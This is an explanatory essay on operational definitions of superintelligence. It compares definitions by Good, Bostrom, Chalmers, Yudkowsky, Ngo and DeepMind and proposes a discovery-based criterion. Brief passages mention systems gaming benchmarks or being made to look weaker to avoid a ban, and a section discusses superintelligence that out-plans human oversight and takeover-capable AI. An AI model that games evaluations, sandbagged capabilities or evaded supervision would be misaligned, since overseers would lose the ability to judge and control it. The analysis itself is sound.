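# Defining superintelligence by what a system discovers: verified, non-obvious improvements across many domains

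## What an operational definition of superintelligence has to do

Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such machines in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined the term in roughly these words. People in the AI industry use it similarly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company founder Guy Zidkia as saying that superintelligence "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field".

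The wording works well enough in conversation, but it doesn't let anyone decide whether a particular system qualifies, and many people now have reason to want to. Researchers aiming for superintelligence need to know when they have reached it. Forecasters who predict when it will arrive need to know which event would prove them wrong, and companies that write the word into a contract need to know when the clause takes effect. Lawmakers may also attach criminal penalties to building it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break a ban on building superintelligence.

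An operational definition of superintelligence specifies which observations determine whether the term applies to a system. Most candidate definitions compare the system with people. Another, the discovery criterion, counts a system as superintelligent once it has produced verified, non-obvious improvements in many high-value domains.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This usage renames existing technology and is unrelated to the definitions discussed here. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that SI covers whatever US law already defined as AI. The statute's definition includes any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations,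 or decisions" towards goals that people set, so a program that recommends films would qualify. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

Usage has been mixed since then. Giella found a State Department page that uses "Super Intelligence" in its opening description and "AI" four times further down. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve SI for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was relying on the older meaning, the one at issue here, which Croxton (2026) calls "an existing term of art" in *'Super Intelligence'*.

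### Three blanks in the usual wording

The definition first needs a list of domains. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, but nobody has settled how many, or which ones. Proving theorems presumably belongs on the list, but it is less clear whether comforting a frightened child does. The choice of domains matters a great deal for present systems because they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find comparable.

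The definition also has to specify a comparison class, the people a system has to outperform. This could be an average adult, the best specialist alive, or a whole profession working together for a decade with all its instruments. A system might beat the average adult at everything and still lose to a good research institute.

The margin is even harder to specify, because in most fields "far exceeds" has no unit. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written of superintelligence that is "1000x smarter" than humans, but no scale exists for checking that number. An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, so multiplying it by a thousand doesn't give a measurable quantity. Sanders and Casar's bill drops the margin and requires only that a system "match or exceed" human performance, but it leaves the domains as "a broad range".

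If each of the three blanks has only three reasonable fillings, there are already 27 possible definitions, and a single system could meet some of them and fail the rest. Two people could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, without noticing that they are using different definitions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusion of consensus". The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it says that the term "superintelligence" has the same problem. It also argues that loose wording is only part of the problem. Choosing which abilities count means deciding which abilities matter, and people differ about that for political and ethical reasons as well as scientific ones. If this is right, no amount of technical care can make the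 choices neutral, but a definition can still state them openly.

### Bridgman and the thermometer

The idea of an operational definition comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, studied matter under extreme pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke. He couldn't tell how high the pressure was until he had built a new gauge, and each new record required another one.

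Bridgman took a similar lesson from Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists had talked for centuries about distant events happening "at the same time" without specifying how anyone would check. Einstein supplied a procedure (send light from both events to the midpoint between them and see whether it arrives together), which revealed a serious mistake in the old concept. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman drew the drastic conclusion that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

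Temperature shows both the appeal of defining a concept by how it is measured and the problem with doing so. If a body's temperature is defined as the reading on a mercury thermometer in contact with it, anyone can take the measurement, and people who do will agree. But a physicist can also measure temperature by the electrical resistance of a platinum wire. Schlesinger (1967), in *Operationalism*, points out that the two instruments rest on different theories, one about how materials expand and the other about how they conduct, and that each captures only part of the concept. On Bridgman's strict view, they measure two different things, though he was willing to use the same name for both where their readings agreed, as a practical convenience.

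In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of kilns so hot that mercury thermometers stopped working, because the mercury vaporised and the glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and made a new scale by assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. The zero of this scale lay above the boiling point of mercury, so it did not overlap with the mercury scale. Customers wanted temperatures in Fahrenheit, so he linked the two scales using the expansion of silver, which he could measure over a range that overlapped with both, and arrived at 21,877°F for one furnace.

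The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe the temperatures on Wedgwood's scale. It put the melting point of silver at four and a half times a full red heat, but every practical chemist who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Daniell's argument, which appealed to fuel, draught and ordinary experience with fires, makes sense only if "temperature" means more than the reading on a piece of clay.

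The standard objection to operationalism is that if the test is the concept, the test cannot be wrong, and nobody can ask whether it is a good one. L. J. Russell argued against Bridgman in 1928, a year after the book came out, that scientists regularly call some procedures better than others, and that this comparison needs something beyond the procedures themselves. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence equating a concept with its operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A more modest practice survived, mostly in psychology, where researchers came to treat an operational definition as a provisional statement of what they would accept as a sign of the thing they were studying.

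Existing tests were made for the human range of ability. If a system answers every question on an exam correctly, its score doesn't show whether it is slightly better than the best human candidate or vastly better. Defining superintelligence therefore requires a new scale above that point, and evidence that it measures the same thing as the old one.

### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

The psychologist Edwin Boring applied the operational idea to intelligence before Bridgman's book appeared. The US Army had tested its recruits during the First World War, and the public was alarmed to learn that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring tried to calm the public with a definition: "Intelligence is what the tests test." In context the line is cautious, though people often quote it as arrogant. Boring called the definition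 narrow, offered it as a starting point until further observation could extend it, and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence".

The harm came from calling a score on a timed set of puzzles "intelligence", then "mental age", and then treating it as a verdict on the nation's adults. Boring noted that the army had competent surgeons who scored low on the tests but whose value nobody doubted. The journalist Walter Lippmann had already mocked intelligence testing in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), where he imagined a committee ordered to devise a test, no more than an hour long, of the athletic capacity of all men everywhere for the whole of their careers.

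The same slide could happen with superintelligence. Someone could stipulate that a system is superintelligent if it scores above a certain mark on a certain set of problems. When a system reached that mark, the announcement that it was superintelligent would be true by definition, but people would take it to mean that a machine now outthinks humanity at nearly everything.

### What passing a test can show

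An operational definition has to make clear what passing its test is supposed to establish. The longest argument about this concerns the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes several readings of the test, which can be grouped into three.

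On the strongest reading, being intelligent just means passing the test, so a thing is intelligent if and only if it passes. Both directions of this claim are easy to attack. For example, an intelligent creature might fail because it refuses to play games of pretence, or because it doesn't share enough of our way of life to pass for one of us, and the definition would wrongly classify it as unintelligent.

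A weaker claim is that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, so whatever passes is intelligent and a failure shows nothing. This was Turing's own view according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which adds that the test is "therefore not a definition". The weaker claim allows for an intelligent creature that fails out of stubbornness, but it is false if something unintelligent can pass. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a being, now known as Blockhead, that runs on a gigantic table with a stored response to everything that could ever happen to it. Blockhead would converse perfectly and, in Block's opinion, have "all of the intelligence of a toaster". One reply is that no such thing could exist. Drew McDermott calculated that a table for a conversation of just 50 exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.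 Blockhead is therefore not a practical worry, but the calculation does not rule out a way of passing without intelligence that needs fewer resources.

The third possibility is that passing is evidence. It raises the probability that the system has the property, by an amount that depends on how long the test runs, how skilled the judges are and how often the system repeats the feat. Later findings can reverse the conclusion, for instance if it emerges that a person was running the machine by remote control. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

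odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a superintelligent system passes ÷ chance that a lesser system passes)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 10% probability that a system is superintelligent, or odds of 1 to 9. If a superintelligent system would pass the test 90% of the time and a lesser one 5% of the time, the ratio of the pass rates is 18, so a pass raises the odds to 2 to 1 and the probability to 67%. If lesser systems would pass 45% of the time, the ratio falls to 2 and a pass raises the probability to only 18%. The superintelligent system's pass rate is the same in both cases, so a pass is weaker evidence in the second only because lesser systems pass more often.

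These readings face different objections. A superintelligent system that nobody had put to work on research would have made no discoveries. Such a system would refute the claim that superintelligence consists in making discoveries, but not the weaker claim that discoveries are sufficient for it. Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes a similar tension among philosophers, who regard Turing's test as hopeless as a sufficient condition and yet feel that it would be mere "orneriness" to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a test can provide overwhelming evidence without providing a logical guarantee.

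### Five requirements

A useful definition of superintelligence lets people decide whether a system meets it, and do so in time to act on the result. It should also capture the property they had in mind, be hard to fake, and suit the purpose they use it for.

An operational definition should lead two informed people who hope for opposite results to the same verdict from the same facts. The Turing test, as Turing described it, does not meet this standard because it specifies too little about the judges, the length of the questioning and the number of sessions. A definition can rely on expert judgement, provided that everyone knows beforehand who the experts are and what they have to determine.

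A definition must also track the intended property, which is easy to sacrifice for decidability. "Multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any person" is decidable, but the electronic computers of the 1940s met it without being superintelligent. A definition like this fails in the same way as the army tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this requirement as external validity. Their example is benchmarks for "language understanding", where researchers still dispute whether a high score has much to do with understanding. Daniell's method is the natural way to check whether a definition meets the requirement, by seeing if its verdict fits with everything else that people know about the system.

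A test can be faked without dishonesty. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is usually called specification gaming. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, or its developers may have tuned it so closely to one benchmark that the score is a poor guide to its other abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that the chase for top scores continues despite such problems because high scores bring money and reputation. A definition with legal or commercial consequences would increase the rewards for gaming the test. If those consequences included a ban, developers could instead gain by making a system look weaker than it is.

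The requirement of timeliness is in tension with the two before it. The most convincing proof that a system is superintelligent would be a long record of achievements that no human institution could match, but by the time such a record exists, it may be too late for precautions. A regulator deciding whether a company may switch the system on cannot wait for that record and will have to settle for earlier, weaker signs.

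How much weakness is tolerable in a definition depends on its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of Turing's test separates the question of whether passing is a sensible goal for research from the question of what to conclude about a machine that passes. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers want a measure that registers partial progress, while a forecaster mainly needs a public event with a date. Parties to a contract need a verdict that neither of them controls. Lawmakers have to weigh two kinds of error, because a threshold that is too low outlaws harmless systems and one that is too high catches dangerous systems late. A lawmaker who fears the second error more will reasonably accept a definition that a scientist would reject as too broad.

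## Definitions that compare a system with people

Definitions that compare a system with people differ mainly in how many people it must outperform and what help those people have. The earliest requires a machine to beat any one person, while the most demanding require it to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts, or everyone alive.

### Beating the cleverest person

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

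The comparison class looks too weak for that argument, because people rarely design advanced machines alone. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that producing a new computer chip takes about 400 engineers. A machine could outperform each engineer individually and still do worse than all 400 working together. If 400 copies of the machine together outperformed the engineers, the definition would have to say whether a team of machines counts as one system. Good also expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together. If so, the cleverest unaided person would stop being the best performer well before the machine arrived.

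Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill with people among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Such an intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom's "practically every" improves on Good's "all" because it allows for minor weaknesses. The online essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything except fine cooking. Good's definition excludes this machine, even though it could cure cancer or conquer the earth.

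In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom settled on the now usual wording, which *Superintelligence Reading Group* quotes. It refers only to "the cognitive performance of humans". It no longer includes the word "best", so it doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with.

The book also describes three forms that superintelligence could take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) illustrates the difference between speed and quality with the example of a dog's brain, which no amount of speeding up would make equivalent to a human one. Each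 form could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things, though not equally easily at first.

The philosopher David Chalmers also defined superintelligence by comparison with the most intelligent human, and he tried to specify how far beyond that person it must be. In *The Singularity* (2010), he uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

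The comparison with a mouse illustrates the margin but doesn't give a unit for measuring it. Suppose that on some scale a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. If "as far beyond" means the same difference, AI++ starts at 199. If it means the same ratio, AI++ starts at 10,000. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has a similar problem. For any scale on which it works, he writes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He also restates the argument using particular capacities, such as programming ability, instead of an overall measure of intelligence. That avoids the problem of the scale but leaves no single point at which a system becomes AI++.

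Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about speed. Chalmers stipulates that going faster, with no other change, does not make a system more intelligent. A perfect emulation of a competent accountant's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original is therefore ordinary AI in his terms, but a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's.

### Beating groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky grades a system's performance in each domain as subhuman, par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). Under his definition, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The optimal grade is needed for games like noughts and crosses, where a careful person can always force a draw, so no system can be significantly better than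 everyone.

Yudkowsky adds a notion of efficiency, which extends the comparison to every human group. Suppose somebody can tell in advance that a system will underestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun by 10%. Then the system is not efficient, since it should have known that too and corrected for it. The same goes for plans. Let U be whatever the system is trying to achieve, and let π₀ be the plan it follows. If a person can find another plan π₁ such that

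E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀]

so that π₁ has the higher expected result by the system's own lights, this counts against the claim that it is superintelligent. The system may still make mistakes, but people can't predict which way they will go.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares systems with groups of people of a stated size working for a stated time. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia, a one-hour AGI has to sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI has to make new scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks one year covers "basically everything", because longer projects such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem can almost always be broken into shorter pieces. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together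 for time t. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working for a year.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed the most detailed comparison in June 2026. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, to mean a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To give this some substance they describe the group:

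- It has tens of thousands of well-coordinated people at expert level.
- They spend ten years on a single problem or task.
- They have the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010.

The system has to outperform such groups reliably and finish faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A footnote defines the group's result as the best that people recruited from the entire population could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size.

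"Tens of thousands" covers a range, so the effort does too:

20,000 experts × 10 years = 200,000 person-years
90,000 experts × 10 years = 900,000 person-years

The system has one year, a tenth of ten years, to surpass the work of between 5,000 and 22,500 full careers of forty years each. It must also be able to do the same for nearly any other problem.

Ngo's comparison involves 8 billion person-years, at least 8,000 times as many as DeepMind's, but it is not always the harder standard to meet. Some experiments have to be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. If a problem needs ten such steps and each takes people a year, 20,000 experts may solve it in ten years, but 8 billion people will not solve it in one. A system could therefore outdo all of humanity over a year and still fail to match DeepMind's hypothetical group.

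Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a superintelligence, since no single person is an expert in everything. Their own definition requires more because they want a clear step up from AGI, by which they mean a system with roughly the abilities of a median person.

### A baseline that moves

DeepMind's definition needs a date because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a standard of human performance without one would keep rising. In the extreme case Genewein and colleagues describe, people may use anything they can build. They could then meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and giving it the task, so no system could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to build one.

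Chalmers had similarly fixed the baseline at the human standards of 2010. He also stipulated that people with brain implants or technologically extended minds count as artificial, so if such a person exceeds the 2010 standard, it counts as a success for AI.

A fixed date creates problems that grow with time. A research institute in 2040, using 2040 instruments, might beat the 2010 group on a great many problems without anyone wanting to call it superintelligent. It is also unclear how much the group may invent along the way. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved its problem about a decade after 2010 with methods researchers developed during that decade. Tens of thousands of experts who spent those ten years only on protein shapes might well have built something like it.

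Knowledge raises the same difficulty as tools. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten, drawing on intuitions built up over many years, could give one-second answers about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time. The commenter suggested that the human should start out knowing only what appears repeatedly on the internet. Ngo replied that preparation counts as part of the task. If an engineer spends a month learning how a new kind of laser sensor behaves and then answers questions about it instantly, it is fair to compare the engineer with a system that also has to do the month's research. This rule is sensible for a month of research but harder to apply to Witten, who built up his knowledge over a career.

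Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does alongside a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and set it aside for two reasons. It raises the bar, perhaps by a lot if people can keep extending their own abilities with AI. The name is also misleading, because someone still has to direct even a very powerful system towards results that people find useful and worthwhile.

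The rejected definition is in some ways more practical, because both sides of the comparison take place now, with current tools. Its main drawback is that a system could meet it too late, since people might still add a little to what the system can do long after it had become capable enough to need precautions.

### Five test cases

A calculator, Deep Blue (the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997) and AlphaFold are each far better than any unaided person at one task. None is superintelligent under these definitions, because all of them require breadth. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold by name. Large corporations and a million copies of a competent worker are harder to classify.

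| Definition | Calculator, Deep Blue, AlphaFold | Large corporation | A million copies of a competent worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No, it isn't a machine | Doubtful |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | No, it isn't an intellect | Doubtful |
| Collective superintelligence, 2014 | No | No, existing organisations are part of the standard | Possibly |
| Chalmers, AI++ | No | No, the margin is too small | Probably not |
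| Yudkowsky | No | No, individuals beat it at quick tasks | No, experts could find its mistakes |
| Ngo, 1 year and 8 billion people | No | No, its staff are among the 8 billion | Probably not |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No, the comparison group is as large | Yes on some tasks, no on others |

Good's and DeepMind's definitions agree about the three narrow systems, but they differ on whether Deep Blue wins at chess. Deep Blue would beat Good's clever individual. It would lose to the experts in DeepMind's definition, because they have the technology of 2010, which includes stronger chess programs.

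Bostrom did not regard companies or the scientific community as intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point about the American retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but any thinking by the company as a whole must have happened months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

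Ngo's framework limits the people's time but not the system's, so slowness doesn't count against a corporation. A corporation could take a week to answer a trivia question and still beat an expert who had one second. It might do quite well against one person (n = 1), but it fails against 8 billion people because they include its own employees, who could do the same work again.

Whether the million copies would outperform the human group depends largely on the task. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so the copies qualify as one system. In a year they supply a million person-years of work, more than the 200,000 to 900,000 in the comparison. They would probably do better at cataloguing every archive in Europe. If the task depends on an idea that no competent worker would have, the millionth copy is no more likely to have it than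 the first. Human groups also gain from their members' different knowledge and approaches, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, while exact copies begin with the same knowledge and blind spots. The copies could specialise later, but how much that would help is an open question.

### Smarter than any human, or smarter than humanity

In 2026 some people who study AI risk argued that "superintelligence" had come to mean two things that need separate names. One is a system smarter than any individual human. The other, which they proposed calling "overwhelming superintelligence", is a system so far beyond humanity as a whole that people would have to change fundamentally to keep up, for example by enhancing their own intelligence.

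The argument for the split is that organised human institutions might be able to supervise a system that is merely smarter than each of their members, as they now supervise brilliant employees, but could not expect to supervise one that out-plans all of them together. The name "overwhelming superintelligence" is deliberately clumsy, to discourage casual use. People already apply "superintelligence" to systems that are very good at some coding tasks and poor at much else, and defenders of its stricter meaning were unlikely to change that.

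Critics replied that whether a system overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence, so the same system might be overwhelming in a badly defended world and manageable in a well-prepared one. For anyone mainly worried about a takeover, a name like "takeover-capable AI" would be more direct. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, an earlier essay, similarly describes the AI to worry about as one that can outwit people who are trying to stop it, even if it doesn't understand cheesecake or comedy.

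The boundary is also less clear than the two names suggest, because systems can be copied. A million systems, each only a little smarter than a person, might together be more than humanity could handle if they coordinated well. One participant proposed comparing the human intelligence that people can actually coordinate with all the machine intelligence that can act together. This human side is much smaller and more realistic than 8 billion people cooperating perfectly. A system could therefore be dangerous to humanity while falling short of Ngo's standard.

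### A comparison nobody can run

Nobody will ever carry out the comparison that DeepMind's definition describes. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per expert per year, the smallest version of the human group would cost $20 billion per problem, and "virtually all tasks" would require thousands of problems. Money would not be enough anyway, because any expert recruited now knows what happened after 2010. Ngo's version would require everyone on Earth to stop what they were doing for a year.

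The obstacle is practical. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that computability theory creates a more fundamental one, because no general method can answer some questions about what an arbitrary program will do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that this reasoning does not apply to every trait a machine might have, so deciding whether a machine is intelligent need not be logically impossible. Even if Fox is wrong, a regulator has to judge only one particular system, which is much easier than finding a method that works for all possible systems.

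Genewein and colleagues can fairly say that they never meant their group of experts as a test. They use "AGI" and "ASI" informally, for two distant regions on a continuum of intelligence, to discuss how systems might get from one to the other. A thought experiment is enough for that purpose, but it would not help two companies settle whether a contract clause had taken effect. Their paper lists measuring general intelligence above the human level with a finite benchmark as an unsolved problem.

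Yudkowsky's efficiency provides an easier check, but mainly for ruling out superintelligence. If one person repeatedly finds better plans than the system, that is good evidence that it isn't superintelligent. Failing to find such a person is much weaker evidence that it is, since people may not have looked hard enough. People can also misjudge which plan is better. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first thought one of its best moves was a mistake.

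Researchers could also run small comparisons and extrapolate. They can test a system against one expert for a day, or ten for a month, following the order of Ngo's ladder of times. But to extrapolate to 20,000 experts, they would have to know how much a group gains from extra members, and *Superintelligence 5* reports finding little evidence on this. A commenter there estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that the total hardly depended on the number of scientists. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easiest discoveries. If the commenter is right, beating 20,000 experts may be little harder than beating 2,000, and the large numbers in these definitions matter less than they appear to.

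For some problems, the human half of the comparison has already been done. Where a whole field has worked on a question for decades without answering it, the record shows what many experts could not do with the tools they had. A system's answer to that question can be compared with this record without recruiting experts for a new test. The record is patchy, because it covers only the questions that people chose to work on, and they seldom coordinated their work. It also doesn't cover abilities such as comforting a frightened child.

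## The proposal to define superintelligence by discovery

The evidence for the discovery criterion comes from questions that a field has tried and failed to answer. An exact version defines a system as superintelligent if, within a period T and on a budget B, it produces at least m qualifying results in each of at least k domains from a list of N.

A qualifying result has to meet five conditions:

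- It is an improvement, so it beats the best result previously known on a stated measure or answers a question that was open.
- It is non-obvious, so skilled people in the field would not have reached it by routine work from what they knew.
- Someone has verified it with a check that does not depend on trusting the system.
- It is valuable, in that people outside the project have a reason to want it.
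- It is attributable to the system rather than to the people and tools around it.

The system passes when it has at least m qualifying results in each of at least k of the N domains.

No single author seems to have proposed the criterion in this form. It combines parts of several published ideas, most of them less strict. Human performance matters to the criterion only because people set the record that the system has to beat, and because specialists' skill determines what counts as routine.

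### How the settings change the verdict

If the period T is long enough, any good research organisation meets the definition. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system in a little over twenty years. It would count as superintelligent if T were 25 years and the other settings were modest. T therefore has to be short, perhaps a year or two, unless the definition excludes organisations made of people.

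The budget B covers money, computing, experiments and human help. If B is large, a system can make discoveries by trial and error instead of insight. Suppose each attempt at an open problem costs $1,000 and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A budget of $100 million pays for 100,000 attempts, which would yield about ten discoveries, while $1 million pays for 1,000 attempts, which would probably yield none.

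Requiring m results in a domain guards against a single lucky result, and requiring k domains tests breadth. The system can earn credit only in the N listed domains, so whoever writes the list has a lot of power over the verdict.

An invented example shows how much these numbers matter. Over three years, a system produces 40 qualifying results in mathematics for $50 million, 12 in algorithm design for $30 million, 3 in materials for $400 million and 1 in drug discovery for $600 million. It attempts nothing in the other six domains on the list. Its first-year results are all in mathematics and algorithm design, and its mathematical results span eight branches.

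| Settings | Domains that reach m | Domains needed (k) | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, $2 billion, m = 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| The same, but one year | 2 | 3 | No |
| The same, but $100 million | 2 | 3 | No |
| The same, but m = 10 | 2 | 3 | No |
| The same, but k = 8 | 4 | 8 | No |
| k = 8, and the list is ten branches of mathematics | 8 | 8 | Yes |

Tightening any one of four settings reverses the original verdict. In the last row, the system passes a high value of k only because someone split its best subject into ten.

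For some purposes, publishing the whole profile would be better than publishing a yes or no. For this system, the profile is four domains at m = 1, three at m = 3, two at m = 10 and one at m = 40. Researchers could follow the profile as it grows, but a contract or law would still need to specify one point on it.

The conditions on each result can also be read loosely or strictly. A strict reading of "attributable" might require the system to choose the problem as well as solve it, while a loose one might accept any result to which it contributed the main idea. "Valuable" is open to at least as wide a range of readings. In August 2025 Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, when a language model would make a significant scientific discovery. He asked Altman to leave aside mathematics and specialised systems such as AlphaFold,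 which narrowed both the domains and the class of systems. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), Altman replied that a lot depended on the meaning of "significant", and that some people might see such a discovery by early 2026 and others not until late 2027.

### The Einstein test

The published proposal most similar to this criterion uses past discoveries instead of new ones. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose giving a system only what people knew before a historic insight, to see whether it can reach that insight, or something formally equivalent, by itself. In their main example, the system receives all the information available before Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

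Benrimoh and colleagues call the insights they have in mind "creative and disruptive". The concepts must not have appeared in any earlier human writing, and must have led to significant changes in human affairs. Insights that a team worked out over many years, such as quantum mechanics, also count. They exclude discoveries that people made by chance, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search. Their example of exhaustive search is the periodic table, which is debatable because Mendeleev left gaps for elements that nobody had yet found.

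The procedure is mostly about keeping hints out:

1. The developers specify their system and its training method, and a committee reviews them.
2. The committee reveals which insight it has chosen.
3. The system receives a dataset containing nothing from after the insight, and trains on it.
4. Historians of science help to write questions that puzzled people at the time, without suggesting what form an answer would take or even that there is one.
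5. The system may ask for experiments. A separate team supplies the results if people of the period could have run them.
6. The system continues until it offers an answer or gives up.

Benrimoh and colleagues want the system to be able to give up, because otherwise it might never stop. They would also limit its time, computing and experiments in proportion to the insight, though they expect people to argue about what limits are reasonable.

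When a test uses a past discovery such as relativity, physicists already know that the discovery is right and that it matters, whereas the discovery criterion requires people to establish both afterwards. But passing the test only shows that the system can match the best human thinkers of the past. Benrimoh and colleagues therefore add another phase, in which the winning systems train on all current data and work on unsolved problems. These would come from mathematics and physics, where people can verify the solutions, and from areas such as medicine and politics, where several answers may be right. This phase is close to the discovery criterion, but it has no fixed values of k and m. The paper describes reproducing one historic insight as remarkable and reproducing five or ten as extraordinary.

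Hints are hard to remove completely, even with a strict cut-off date. The people who design the system and assemble the data already know relativity, and libraries chose to preserve and digitise some papers because later physics made them important.

A system might fail the historical test and still make great discoveries with today's data, because modern AI systems learn from enormous quantities of text and far less of it existed in 1905. Benrimoh and colleagues concede this, but they expect at least some future superintelligent systems to pass, because humans become experts with much less human-produced data. They consider passing a strong sign of potential superintelligence and don't think failing rules it out.

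Interviewing Altman in August 2025, Cleo Abram asked a version of the same question: when would an AI system given all of physics up to 1899 come up with general relativity? Altman applied the question to future discoveries, and wondered whether a superintelligence could complete high-energy physics just by thinking about existing data. He suspected that much of science would need new instruments and experiments, which take time. If he is right, using a single value of T for every domain favours mathematics, which doesn't need physical experiments.

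### New science as the mark of superintelligence

Altman has tied superintelligence to discovery more directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, quotes an interview from late 2025 in which he expected that within a couple of years AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would start to feel like "something we could properly call superintelligence". But a few weeks earlier he had told Abram that a system would feel like superintelligence if it did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and ran the company better than he could. This earlier answer compares the system with a group of people and includes management, which the discovery criterion leaves out unless someone adds it to the list.

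Altman's later version depends on the word "cannot". A new result shows only that people had not already made the discovery. Whether they could have made it with more time, more money or a better idea of where to look is a counterfactual question. The discovery criterion instead uses "non-obvious", a lower standard that specialists can at least debate using evidence. Patent offices apply a similar standard to inventions.

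People at OpenAI also describe their goal as a rate of progress. Fortune (2025) quotes an essay in which Altman, writing about AI research, imagined doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which is 10 or 120 times the normal rate. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) gives the tenfold figure for science in general. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports a fivefold figure from Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for AI and science.

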